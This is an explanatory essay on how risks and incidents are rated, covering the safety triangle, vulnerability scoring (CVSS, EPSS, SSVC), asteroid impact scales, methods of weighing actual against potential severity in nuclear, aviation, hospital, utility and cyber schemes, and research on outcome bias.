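Even a stable ratio wouldn't show that preventing minor accidents prevents major ones. Suppose a refinery has 3,000 slips and cuts in a decade, one of which is fatal. It also overfills a processing column ten times, and one overfill causes an explosion that kills 15 people. Halving the slips and cuts would remove almost half of the recorded events, but expected deaths would fall only from 16 to 15.5.

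In 2005, workers overfilled a column at BP's Texas City refinery, and the explosion that followed killed 15 people. An independent panel chaired by James Baker reported in 2007 that BP had wrongly taken its improving injury rates as evidence that it was controlling the danger of fires and explosions.

### Do minor and major events share causes?

The common-cause hypothesis, if true, would make the triangle useful. It holds that harmless and harmful events have the same causes and differ mainly in luck. It does not imply any particular ratio between them, because two kinds of event could share all their causes and occur in a ratio of 5 to 1 or 5,000 to 1.

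Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf (2004), in *Accident Versus Near Miss Causation*, argued that earlier critics had confused the two claims, and tested the hypothesis on British railway incidents. They sorted the causes of each incident into 21 types and compared how often each type appeared in incidents with injuries or deaths, incidents with damage only, and near misses. The proportions differed significantly for only three of the 21 types.

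That is qualified support. If there had been no real differences, about one of the 21 comparisons would have been significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so three suggests that some differences were real. A test can also miss differences when the groups are small. And sharing a type of cause is a loose kind of similarity, since poor communication can lead to a collision when it is between a driver and a signaller, or to a bruise when it is about a wet platform.

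In a paper on the factors that influence the existence of Heinrich's safety triangle, Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore (2018) studied more than 25,000 American mining sites over 13 years. They found that less serious incidents at a site helped to predict deaths there. The size of the data set matters because a typical site has no deaths in most years, so there is nothing to compare at a single site.

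Results from other industries are less favourable. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang (2000) compared major American airlines and found that those with more non-fatal incidents had, if anything, a slightly lower risk of passenger deaths. With so few airlines and crashes, this is weak evidence of a negative relationship, but it doesn't support a positive one. Matthew Hallowell and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, analysed 17 years of data covering about 3 trillion hours of work. They found no discernible association between deaths and TRIR, the rate of injuries serious enough that American employers must record them, and attributed at least 96% of the variation in TRIR to chance.

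The mining result and the Hallowell result can both be right. A badly run mine may have more injuries of every kind than a well-run one, and a comparison across thousands of sites over many years can detect this. But a drop in one company's injury rate last year doesn't show that a death there has become less likely. The rate may have dropped by chance, or because managers bought better gloves. Measures that prevent minor injuries reduce deaths only if they also act on the causes of deaths.

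### Which harmless events are informative

Overfilling a column and cutting a finger are both harmless to everyone else in the refinery, but only the overfill is a step towards an explosion. Analysts can distinguish the two kinds of event by checking whether they can describe the remaining steps to the severe outcome. The precursor program applies this test by design, since it gives an event a probability only through a path in its model. General counts of minor accidents include events whether or not such a path exists.

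An earlier example occurred at Davis-Besse in September 1977. A false signal cut off water to one of its steam generators, and a relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened nine times and then stuck open. Operators got the plant under control. Eighteen months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. Operators there misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

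The 1977 event was therefore a precursor in the fullest sense, but a program that passed on only its calculated probability would have put it near the bottom of the list of significant precursors. The NRC's figure is one in 1,000, and 29 other precursors before Three Mile Island have higher ones. The most useful information was the sequence of events, from which operators at similar plants could have learned what a stuck valve looked like and how not to respond to it.

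An event on a known path can also provide evidence that a safeguard works. If the grid fails three times in five years and the diesels start every time, the plant has reason to think that grid failures are more common than it had assumed, and slight evidence that its diesels are reliable. The evidence about the grid should usually count for more, because three successes barely help to distinguish diesels that fail once in 100 demands from diesels that fail once in 1,000.

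## Rating a danger before any harm occurs

A precursor calculation starts with something that went wrong at a particular plant. Software security teams usually have to rate a flaw before anyone has used it in an attack, because they want to fix it first. They can't fix every flaw at once. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, puts the number of new software and hardware flaws in the tens of thousands a year.

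The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the usual guide to which security flaws matter most, and scores them from 0 to 10. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a US non-profit, maintains it. CVSS rates the flaw itself, while other scales rate cyberattacks that have already occurred.

### From a flaw to a number

Most published scores are *base scores*, which depend only on the flaw and don't change over time. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* uses exploitability metrics to describe how an attack works and impact metrics to describe what it achieves. It assigns a fixed number to each metric's possible values.

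| Metric | What it describes | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How remote the attacker can be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | The access an attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction | Whether somebody else has to do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
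| Confidentiality | How much the attacker can read | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Integrity | How much the attacker can alter | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Availability | How far the attacker can shut the system down | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

An eighth metric, scope, raises the score if the damage can spread to components under separate security control. The constants above are for flaws whose damage can't spread this way.

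Analysts assume a "reasonable worst case", in which the attacker already knows about the flaw and the target's standard defences. If the attack works only on a certain configuration, they assume the target has it. They must also be confident that an attacker could achieve the outcome they rate, which makes it similar to the worst credible outcome in the aviation schemes. However, FIRST limits the base score to technical effects and leaves out lives, money and the number of customers affected. Stealing all of a hospital's patient records or all of a bowling club's fixture lists therefore counts as a total loss of confidentiality.

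Suppose an attacker can take complete control of a server over the internet, without a password, special conditions or help from a user. The damage stays on that server. The two parts of the score are:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

To one decimal place these are 5.9 and 3.9. The unrounded sum is 9.76, which the rules round up to 9.8. Scores of 9.0 or more are Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 High, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium and anything lower, apart from zero, Low. Changing the flaw changes the score as follows:

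| Flaw | Impact | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server flaw above | 5.87 | 3.89 | 9.8 |
| Same, but a user has to do something | 5.87 | 2.84 | 8.8 |
| Same, but the attacker has to touch the machine | 5.87 | 0.91 | 6.8 |
| Same, but every exploitability metric has its lowest value | 5.87 | 0.12 | 6.0 |
| As easy as the server flaw, but with only a slight loss of confidentiality | 1.41 | 3.89 | 5.3 |

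The formula adds exploitability and impact, whereas expected harm is probability multiplied by severity. Between the first and fourth rows, exploitability falls by a factor of 32, but the score falls by less than half. If exploitability were a probability, the expected harm would fall by 97%. A flaw that is extremely hard to exploit therefore still gets a Medium score if its impact is high enough.

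FIRST's committee fitted the CVSS formula to expert opinions about severity, not to any record of damage. The committee sorted real flaws into severity groups, then worked with the consultancy Deloitte to adjust the formula until it roughly reproduced those groups. A 2022 draft of NIST's *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation* found that the formula's scores differed from the maintainers' judgements by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most, which is a close fit.

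### Ranked groups in version 4.0

The current version, 4.0, described in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), replaces this formula with a table of scores for ranked groups of metric values. It also splits attack complexity into two metrics, one for defences the attacker has to defeat and one for other conditions the attack depends on. It replaces scope with separate metrics for the impact on other systems.

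FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains how the committee made the ranking. The metrics allow about 15 million combinations, too many to rank one by one, so the committee sorted them into 270 groups of similar severity. Experts compared the groups in pairs, and the committee ranked them using the Elo method, which chess organisations use to rank players, counting the group judged more severe as the winner. Five of the committee's more than 30 members marked the boundaries between Low, Medium, High and Critical, and the committee averaged their choices. The most severe combination in each group takes the group's score from the table, and milder ones score slightly less.

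CVSS is an ordinal scale, so a flaw that scores 8 isn't twice as severe as one that scores 4.

A base score can be adjusted for evidence of attacks. Version 3.1 had three metrics for this, covering the state of attack code, the availability of a fix and confidence in the report. Version 4.0 keeps only the one for attack code, now called exploit maturity, and gives it a larger effect. For the server flaw, the scores are:

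| Evidence | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported attacks or ready-made attack tools | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| Only proof-of-concept code | 9.3 | 8.9 |
| Neither | 9.0 | 8.1 |

In both versions, an analyst with no information gets the score in the top row, so evidence can lower the score but never raise it. The committee made the possible reduction larger because of complaints that many base scores were too high, but even in version 4.0 this flaw's score drops by only 1.2 points when no attacks are known.

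### Ease of attack and likelihood of attack

FIRST defines "exploitability" as the "ease and technical means" of exploiting a flaw, not the probability that someone will exploit it. Likelihood affects the score only indirectly. Flaws that attackers can reach over a network score higher partly because more people could attack them, but the metrics don't measure whether anyone wants to. A flaw in email software on a million servers and an identical flaw in a discontinued model railway controller with 40 users could both score 9.8, even though criminals have more reason to learn how to attack the email software.

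Attackers use only a small fraction of the flaws that become public. SecPod's *What Is EPSS (Exploit Prediction Scoring System)?*, a page from a security vendor, puts the share at 2% to 7%, a range that has circulated in the field since about 2020. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* gives a newer figure, reporting signs of exploitation for about 12,000 flaws a month. Roughly 270,000 flaws had been published by then, so the share was between 4% and 5%. Both figures count only detected attacks, so the true share must be higher by an unknown amount.

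Many exploited flaws affect very few organisations. In Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, half never appeared in more than one organisation in 5,000, and fewer than 5% reached more than one in ten. If 5% of published flaws are exploited and 5% of those become widespread, only one in 400 published flaws is a common problem.

### Supplying the missing likelihood

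The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also oversees, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw somewhere in the next 30 days. A machine-learning model makes the estimates from information such as published attack code, online mentions and past attacks. According to *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), the group behind EPSS formed in 2020 and grew to 170 members, including practitioners, researchers and officials. Version 4 came out on 17 March 2025, as Infosecurity Europe's *How Organisations Can Benefit from Integrating EPSS v4* reports.

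Empirical Security, which develops the model, gives an example in which a team fixes 6% of all flaws instead of 50.7%, for "roughly the same security outcome". Efficiency, the share of fixed flaws that attackers exploit, rises to 47%. These are the developer's own figures, but a large reduction in work is plausible when so few flaws are ever exploited.

An EPSS probability is closer to *p* than anything in the base score, but it is the chance that a flaw will be exploited anywhere, not at a particular company. If attackers are almost certain to use a flaw against one organisation in 5,000, the flaw's EPSS probability could be near 100% while the average organisation's chance of being attacked through it is 0.02%.

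NIST also warns that some EPSS values are known to be inaccurate. It proposes another metric, which combines a flaw's past EPSS estimates to give the probability that attackers have already exploited it. If a flaw had a 5% chance of exploitation in each of 12 successive 30-day periods, the chance of at least one exploitation would be 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. This calculation treats the periods as independent, and any errors in the EPSS estimates carry over into the result.

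Since November 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has taken a more direct approach by publishing a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. It lists a flaw only if there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it and a clear way to deal with it. A 2021 directive required federal civilian agencies to fix the listed flaws by set dates. At the end of 2025 the catalogue had about 1,500 entries, or roughly 0.5% of all published flaws, far below the 4% to 5% in the EPSS data. A flaw's absence from the catalogue is therefore weak evidence that nobody is using it. The catalogue is in effect an outcome-based scale with two levels, because somebody must be attacked through a flaw before CISA lists it.

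Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision. CERT/CC, the security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published the first version in 2019. SSVC uses decision trees, which can differ for different kinds of organisation. With CISA's version, an analyst judges whether attackers are using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, whether it gives them partial or total control, and how much essential services and public well-being depend on the system. These judgements lead to one of four decisions, from "Track" (fix the flaw on the normal schedule) to "Act" (fix it as soon as possible).

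Suppose attackers could automate an attack on the server flaw, and the server is of medium importance. CISA's tree gives "Track" if no attack code exists and "Act" if attackers start using the flaw, while the base score is 9.8 in both cases. The tree can't rank two flaws that both end at "Act", but it shows which answer led to the decision, so a manager who disagrees knows what to dispute.

### Using the score as a measure of risk

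A central complaint in CERT/CC's 2018 criticism of CVSS was that organisations used a severity score as if it measured risk. Security firm Sophos notes that organisations often use CVSS scores to decide what to patch first. Some rules encourage this. Under the payment card industry's security standard, for example, a company generally fails its external scan if the scan finds a flaw scoring 4.0 or more, whether or not anyone has ever attacked such a flaw.

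The maintainers reply that this misuses the base score. The version 4.0 guide says base scores "should not be used alone to assess risk", and NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* describes CVSS as "not a measure of risk". FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* recommends that organisations add threat metrics for known attacks and environmental metrics for their own systems. FIRST also asks publishers to label scores by the metrics used, with "CVSS-B" for a base score and "CVSS-BTE" for a score that uses all three kinds.

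The adjustments can be large. Suppose the flawed server is on an isolated network and used only for tests, so losing it or its data would hardly matter. Under version 3.1, changing the attack vector from "network" to "adjacent" lowers exploitability to 2.84. Setting the importance of confidentiality, integrity and availability to "low" reduces impact to 4.02. Together, these changes lower the score from 9.8 to 6.9, which is Medium.

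The reply correctly describes what the base score means, but it leaves the hardest work to the organisations that use the score. They have to know what every machine does and track attacks on thousands of flaws, while NIST's national database gives them only base scores. If they add nothing, the score uses worst-case defaults. FIRST claims only that a fully adjusted score is "much closer" to risk. That score still ranks severity without including probability, and analysts can disagree about the metric values behind it.

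### Collision probability and energy in the Torino scale

Astronomers also rate dangers before they do any harm, but their scale includes a calculated probability. The Torino scale, which the planetary scientist Richard Binzel devised and astronomers adopted after a 1999 meeting in Turin, rates the threat from an asteroid or comet from 0 to 10. The level depends on the chance that the object will hit the Earth and the energy it would release.

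| Level | Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Practically no chance of a collision, or an object too small to do much damage |
| 1 | Green | A routine discovery, with an extremely unlikely collision |
| 2 | Yellow | A somewhat close pass, with a very unlikely collision |
| 3 | Yellow | At least a 1% chance of a collision that would cause local destruction |
| 4 | Yellow | At least a 1% chance of a collision that would devastate a region |
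| 5–7 | Orange | A serious but uncertain threat of regional devastation (5) or global catastrophe (6 and 7) |
| 8–10 | Red | A certain collision, with local (8), regional (9) or global (10) destruction |

The combination is coarse. By these definitions, a small asteroid with a 60% chance of hitting the Earth would rate only Level 3, because Levels 4 to 7 require a larger object and Level 8 requires certainty. Energy is also only a rough guide to potential severity, as wind speed is for a tornado.

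### The rise and fall of asteroid 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024 a survey telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid that seemed to have a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. By late January, NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) put the chance above 1% and estimated that the asteroid was 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to cause local destruction, so it reached Level 3. Only Apophis, which briefly reached Level 4 in December 2004, has had a higher rating.

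The size estimate left the energy very uncertain because energy increases with the cube of the diameter. A 90-metre asteroid would release about 11 times as much energy as a 40-metre one. A 55-metre asteroid with the density of ordinary rock and a speed of about 17 kilometres a second would release the equivalent of roughly 8 megatons of TNT. The whole range fell within the scale's local category, so the level depended on the probability of impact.

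NASA's estimate rose to 3.1% on 18 February, and ESA's peaked at 2.8%. Two days later, NASA's estimate was 0.28% and the rating had dropped to Level 1. By 24 February, the estimate was 0.004% and the asteroid was at Level 0.

A rise followed by a sudden fall is normal when astronomers refine an orbit. Suppose they know only that the asteroid will be somewhere along a line 1.3 million kilometres long when it crosses the Earth's path, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 13,000 kilometres wide, so if it lies on that line, the chance of a collision is about 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 430,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%, even though the asteroid hasn't changed course. When the line shrinks again, to 100,000 kilometres, the chance either rises to 13% or drops to zero because the Earth is no longer on the line, as happened with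 2024 YR4.

Astronomers also use the Palermo scale, which compares a possible impact with the background danger from all objects of at least the same energy. The Palermo value is the logarithm of the ratio between the collision probability and the number of such impacts expected before the date in question. The scale's formula for the yearly background rate is 0.03 × *E*^−0.8, where *E* is the energy in megatons. For 8 megatons, that is about 0.0057 a year, or 0.045 over the nearly eight years to December 2032. When the collision probability peaked, the ratio was 0.031 ÷ 0.045, or about 0.7, which gives a Palermo value of about −0.16. Even then, this asteroid was slightly less of a danger than all the other objects of at least that energy that might have struck without warning by the same date.

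Level 3 could have been the right rating even though it later fell to Level 0. If the 3.1% estimate was sound, about 97 of every 100 such warnings should end with a miss. The asteroid stayed on much the same course throughout, and the probability reflected astronomers' uncertainty about that course. In 2025 NASA still gave it about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon, a risk the Torino scale doesn't cover.

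A CVSS base score does not fall in that way. A flaw scored at 9.8 keeps that score even after every user has installed the fix, because the score describes the flaw and not the remaining danger. A Torino level can change with new observations, so anyone who quotes one has to give its date.

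## Ways to combine actual and potential severity

An asteroid that misses the Earth does no harm, so its rating depends only on what could have happened. Many other events do some harm and could have done more, so a scheme needs a rule for combining actual and potential severity. That rule can determine whether a death ranks above a near catastrophe, even when everyone agrees on the facts.

The invented events from the opening section illustrate this. Event A killed one person and could not have been worse. Events B and C hurt nobody, but Event B had a 1 in 10 chance of killing 150 people, and Event C had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing the same number.

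### Five rules applied to three events

The table below counts total deaths, so the potential figure for Event A is the one death that happened.

| Rule | Event A | Event B | Event C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the higher of actual and potential | 1 | 150 | 150 | B and C tie, then A |
| Take the higher, but cap potential below one death | 1 | Below 1 | Below 1 | A, then B and C tie |
| Replace actual with potential | 1 | 150 | 150 | B and C tie, then A |
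| Multiply potential by closeness | 1 × 1 = 1 | 150 × 0.1 = 15 | 150 × 0.0001 = 0.015 | B, A, C |
| Report both numbers | 1 actual, 1 potential | 0 actual, 150 potential | 0 actual, 150 potential | No single order |

Using the higher of actual and potential severity gives the same results here as using potential severity alone, but the two methods differ for freak accidents. Suppose someone trips on a flat office floor, hits his head and dies. An analyst might judge the worst credible outcome of such a trip to be a broken wrist. Using potential severity alone would then rate the death as a broken wrist, while using the higher of the two would still rate it as a death.

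When an event did some harm and could have done more, the analyst multiplies the possible further harm by its probability and adds the result to the actual harm. If an explosion killed two people and had a 1 in 10 chance of killing 30 others, the total is two actual deaths plus three expected ones, or five.

INES uses a capped rule, and the European aviation scheme in effect multiplies potential by closeness. Rating the same three events on INES requires assuming that the deaths are from radiation and that each remaining safety layer fails once in 100 demands. Rating them on the aviation scheme requires assuming that each step in the barrier score makes an accident ten times less likely.

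| Scale | Event A | Event B | Event C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INES | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 | A, B, C |
| European aviation scheme | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 | B, A, C |

INES gives Events B and C different ratings because its ratings depend, up to a cap, on how close an event came to causing harm. But it still rates a single radiation death above any harmless event, while the aviation scheme can rate a near collision above a fatal crash.

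### The value judgements behind the orders

A cap gives actual harm absolute priority over the risk of harm. That suits a rating meant for the public, but the cap is hard to defend as a guide to prevention. Event B would still rank below Event A if the chance of 150 deaths had been 99%. An authority that could prevent either another Event A or another Event B would save 15 times as many lives, on average, by preventing Event B.

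Multiplying by closeness gives expected deaths the same weight as certain ones, so Event B outranks Event A whenever the chance of disaster is greater than 1 in 150. The ranking therefore depends on the estimate, and if one analyst puts the chance at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in 200, they will disagree about which event was worse.

Someone can consistently accept both orders, because the outcome of Event A was worse and the situation in Event B was more dangerous.

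Taking the higher figure without a cap rates a possible death the same as an actual one, however unlikely the death was. That may be sensible if the rating is used only to decide whether to investigate, and missing a dangerous fault is far worse than investigating unnecessarily. It isn't sensible when there are 2,000 events like Event C a year and only enough staff to investigate 20.

Replacing actual severity with potential severity reflects the view that luck should not affect a rating. Two drivers who run the same red light at the same speed get the same rating, even if only one hits a pedestrian. This works for rating the driving, but the pedestrian's family would reasonably object if it were the only rating published.

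Reporting actual and potential severity as two separate numbers loses the least information and leaves the value judgement to the reader. However, someone who has to choose which event to investigate first must still weigh one number against the other, and may not record how they did it.

### One matrix for harm and close calls

Hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) rate events with a Safety Assessment Code (SAC). According to the VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Root Cause Analysis*, the code can determine whether staff must carry out a root cause analysis, a structured investigation of why an event happened. The code applies to events that harmed someone and to near misses, which the VA calls close calls.

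The code combines severity with how often such an event is likely to happen at the hospital. An archived copy of VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Safety Assessment Code (SAC) Matrix* has these scores, with 3 as the highest risk:

| Expected frequency | Catastrophic | Major | Moderate | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: several times in a year | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Occasional: several times in one to two years | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
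| Uncommon: sometime in two to five years | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Remote: sometime in five to 30 years | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The last three rows are identical, so frequency changes the score only for frequent events of major or moderate severity. A catastrophic event scores 3 even if it is likely to happen only once in 30 years. PSQH's *Report from NPSF Revitalizes Root Cause Analysis* gives the example of a close call that is unlikely to recur but warrants a review because it could be catastrophic.

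Frequency is also different from closeness, which has no row or column in the matrix. Closeness affects the score only through the choice of scenario, because staff rate a close call on "the most likely 'worst case'". Event A would score 3 because somebody died, and Event B would score 3 because many people could have died. Event C would also score 3 if the rater accepts 150 deaths as the scenario. A rater who thinks that outcome is too remote might choose a minor one instead, which would lower the score to 1. A three-way tie is acceptable if the matrix is only used to select events for investigation, but it doesn't help staff decide which to investigate first.

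Read literally, the instructions can give an event that did slight harm a lower score than one that did none. VA tells staff to rate an actual adverse event on the patient's actual condition. Suppose two patients fall and hit their heads in the same way. One is unhurt, so that fall is a close call, and it scores 3 because it could have been fatal. The other has a bruise that needs no extra care, so that fall is minor and scores 1.

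The Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts patient safety agency, avoids this problem in a worked example based on VA's matrix. A patient falls and hits their head on a hard object, with only minor consequences. The evaluator rates the potential severity as catastrophic because similar falls could have killed someone, then uses the more severe of the actual and potential ratings, which gives a score of 3. But under the general instructions in the center's *Safety assessment code matrix*, hospitals should still rate actual events on the patient's true condition, so a hospital could follow either rule.

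VA has kept the code. The VA inspector general's *Review of Veterans Health Administration's Multi-Tiered Patient Safety Program* (2023) notes that a new directive with similar language on the program replaced the 2011 patient safety handbook in March 2023. *High Reliability Newsletter March 2026* (2026) describes new software that guides teams in analyzing events with high SAC scores. The software is part of a reporting system that VA shares with the Department of Defense.

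New Zealand's version of the code seems to have moved towards rating events on actual harm. The Health Quality and Safety Commission's *SAC Matrix* (2012) told health providers to rate adverse events on their actual outcome and near misses on their most likely potential outcome. Providers could choose whether to report incidents with a high potential rating to the national repository. The Commission's *Severity Assessment Code (SAC) examples 2019–20* (2019) says, without giving a reason, that "all events should be rated on actual outcome for the consumer". Since the examples are mainly about reporting adverse events, they are weak evidence that hospitals stopped rating near misses on potential altogether.

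### High energy and missing controls

American electric companies added potential severity because actual injuries had become a poor guide to deaths. Their recordable injuries fell steadily for a decade while the rate of serious injuries and deaths levelled off. Serious cases were also too rare for one company to find patterns in them. The Edison Electric Institute (EEI), the association of investor-owned electric companies, therefore released a classification in 2020 that includes events that caused no harm. Hallowell (2023) describes the revised version in *Safety Classification and Learning (SCL) Model*.

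The EEI working group had found that asking whether an incident could have caused a serious injury was useless, because a sufficiently creative analyst can always say yes. The model asks four narrower questions:

1. Was high energy present?
2. Did a high-energy incident occur?
3. Did someone suffer a serious injury?
4. Was a direct control present?

High energy means more than 500 foot-pounds. Above that level, EEI considers a serious injury or death the most likely result. Hazards such as a suspended load, a fall from four feet or contact with 50 volts count as high energy without any calculation. An incident occurs if the energy is no longer under control and touches a worker or comes within six feet of one. The six-foot limit doesn't apply if the worker has no clear way to escape.

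A direct control is a barrier that targets the specific energy source and still works if somebody makes a mistake during the job. Machine guards and fall arrest harnesses qualify, but training, warning signs and ordinary hard hats do not.

EEI uses the example of an eight-pound tool 70 feet above other workers. If it falls, its energy is 8 × 70 = 560 foot-pounds, just over the threshold. Applying the definitions to several possible endings gives the following classes:

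| What happens to the tool | Class | Priority for learning |
|---|---|---|
| The worker keeps hold of it, but it has no lanyard and nothing shields the people below | Exposure | Second |
| It lands seven feet from someone, with no control in place | Exposure | Second |
| It lands five feet from someone, with no control in place | Potential serious injury or fatality | Highest |
| It kills someone, with no control in place | High-energy serious injury or fatality | Highest |
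| A proper lanyard catches it | Capacity or success | Second |

In the last row, the class is "capacity" if the falling tool came close enough to someone to count as an incident, and "success" if it didn't.

EEI recommends spending as much time and effort on a potential serious injury as on an actual one, because luck was the only difference. A serious injury that involved little energy, such as a broken ankle from the last step of a staircase, also gets the highest priority. The model therefore uses the higher of actual and potential severity, but potential severity counts only when high energy came close to a worker and no direct control was in place.

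This sorts the invented events differently from VA's matrix, and the number of possible deaths doesn't affect the priority. Event A gets the highest priority because of the death. Event B gets it too if only luck saved the 150 people. Event C gets second priority if the reliable valve between it and disaster counts as a direct control.

The fixed thresholds replace much of the guesswork, but small differences in weight or distance can change an event's priority. A seven-pound tool at the same height has 490 foot-pounds of energy, so dropping it beside someone is a low-severity event, the lowest of the model's three priorities. Dropping the eight-pound tool goes from the highest priority to the second if it lands two feet farther away.

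The 500 foot-pound threshold may also be too low for the claim attached to it. It equals about 680 joules, but an appendix to the same document gives serious injury as the most likely result only above 1,500 joules. Between 500 and 1,500 joules, the most likely result is medical treatment or lost work time. The eight-pound tool carries about 760 joules after a 70-foot fall and would have to fall nearly 140 feet to reach 1,500. Erring toward too many investigations is defensible, but a threshold this low identifies events that could have been serious, not necessarily ones that most likely would have been.

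EEI decided against using the number of potential serious injuries as a performance measure for now. A rise could mean that work had become more dangerous or that workers were more willing to report. EEI instead suggests tracking how often observers find direct controls in place around high-energy hazards, which doesn't require waiting for an incident.

Companies can also change what counts as potential. Vistra's *SCL Model & Energy-Based Safety (2026 Update)* (2026) describes the power company's own version of the model, which accepts either a direct control or a looser standard it calls a "Best Defense". A harmless release of high energy with only a Best Defense is classed as capacity, so it would drop from EEI's highest priority to its second.

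### Averaging observed and potential impact

The US National Cyber Incident Scoring System (NCISS) mixes actual and potential severity in one average. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* list its eight attributes. Three mainly measure harm already done: the effect on the organisation's functions, the effect on its information, and how hard recovery will be. The other five are what the intruders did, where in the network they did it, who they appear to be, how far other sectors depend on the victim, and the potential impact.

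*Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region* explains that the analyst multiplies the score for each answer by the weight of its category, then adds up the results. The total is a number from 0 to 100, which corresponds to a priority level. An intrusion that has done no damage can therefore still get a substantial score.

Suppose intruders enter a power grid's control system but damage nothing, while other attackers wipe all of a small shop's files. The scores and weights below are invented.

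| | Three harm attributes | Five other attributes | Total with equal weights | Total with 60% of the weight on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid intrusion | 0 each | 80 each | 50 | 32 |
| Attack on the shop | 100 each | 10 each | 44 | 64 |

The harmless intrusion ranks first with equal weights, but shifting weight towards actual harm reverses the order. The weights therefore contain a value judgement that would be explicit in a cap. They also limit how much potential impact alone can add to the score. With eight equal weights, the limit is 12.5 points, however large the possible disaster.

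Outsiders can't reproduce the government's choice from the public calculator. US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* describes its values as "notional", says the government uses a different configuration, and recommends that organisations choose values to suit their needs. Two organisations could therefore agree on every fact about an intrusion and still score it differently.

### Grading only the realised loss

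Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit, rates cyber events on a five-point scale by their cost and how many are affected. SCL's *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre*, an article by a member of the Centre's leadership, says the scale runs from £100 million for Category 1 to more than £5 billion for Category 5. The article compares it to the Saffir-Simpson hurricane scale, which rates the strength of the hazard by wind speed. The Centre rates losses instead, so a powerful attack that cost little would not be rated higher for its strength.

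In late August 2025, a cyberattack forced the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover to shut down its computer systems and stop production for weeks. The Centre rated the attack Category 3. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* reports that the attack harmed more than 5,000 other organisations as its effects spread through the supply chain.

Even this realised loss is partly an estimate. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*, the Centre's analysts add up costs such as lost business, rebuilding computer systems and disruption to suppliers. Wells (2025) gives a modelled range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. But the uncertainty is about how much damage the attack did, and later accounts can narrow it.

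Potential severity plays a small part in which events the Centre considers. SC Magazine UK's *Cyber Events Now Assessed on Severity* reports that the Centre considers events with a potential financial impact above £100 million that affect several organisations, if enough data is available. Suppose engineers find malicious code in software used by 5,000 companies and remove it the night before it would have shut them all down. The Centre might consider the case but would presumably not assign a category, because there was almost no loss to count. The American system would still score the intrusion, and the score would be high if the weights favoured potential impact.

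## How reliably people judge what could have happened

Any rule that counts potential severity relies on someone to judge what could have happened, and that person usually knows what did happen. Psychologists have found that knowing the outcome changes how people judge a decision, even when they learn nothing new about the decision from it.

### Outcome bias

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) paid 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to evaluate 15 medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. Each student read two versions of the case, well apart in the questionnaire, one in which the operation succeeded and one in which the man died. The students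 rated the quality of the physician's thinking from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

The average rating was 0.85 after a success and −0.05 after a death, although the physician had the same information both times. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, decisions that turned out well scored 0.70 points higher on average. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of the comparisons and the failed version higher in 9%. In the rest they gave equal ratings, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer.

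If an investigator doesn't know how risky an operation was, a death is some evidence that it was very risky. Baron and Hershey stated the probabilities, so the outcome could not serve as evidence of the risk. In a later experiment, they told 40 students about gambles on a fair roulette wheel, including a choice between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students rated the decision to gamble 7.5 on average when the gamble won and −6.5 when it lost.

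Knowing that outcomes shouldn't count doesn't seem to remove the bias. Baron and Hershey later questioned eight of the original 20 students. Seven said they should not have taken outcomes into account, but their ratings still showed the bias. The ratings of all four who believed they had ignored the outcome also showed it.

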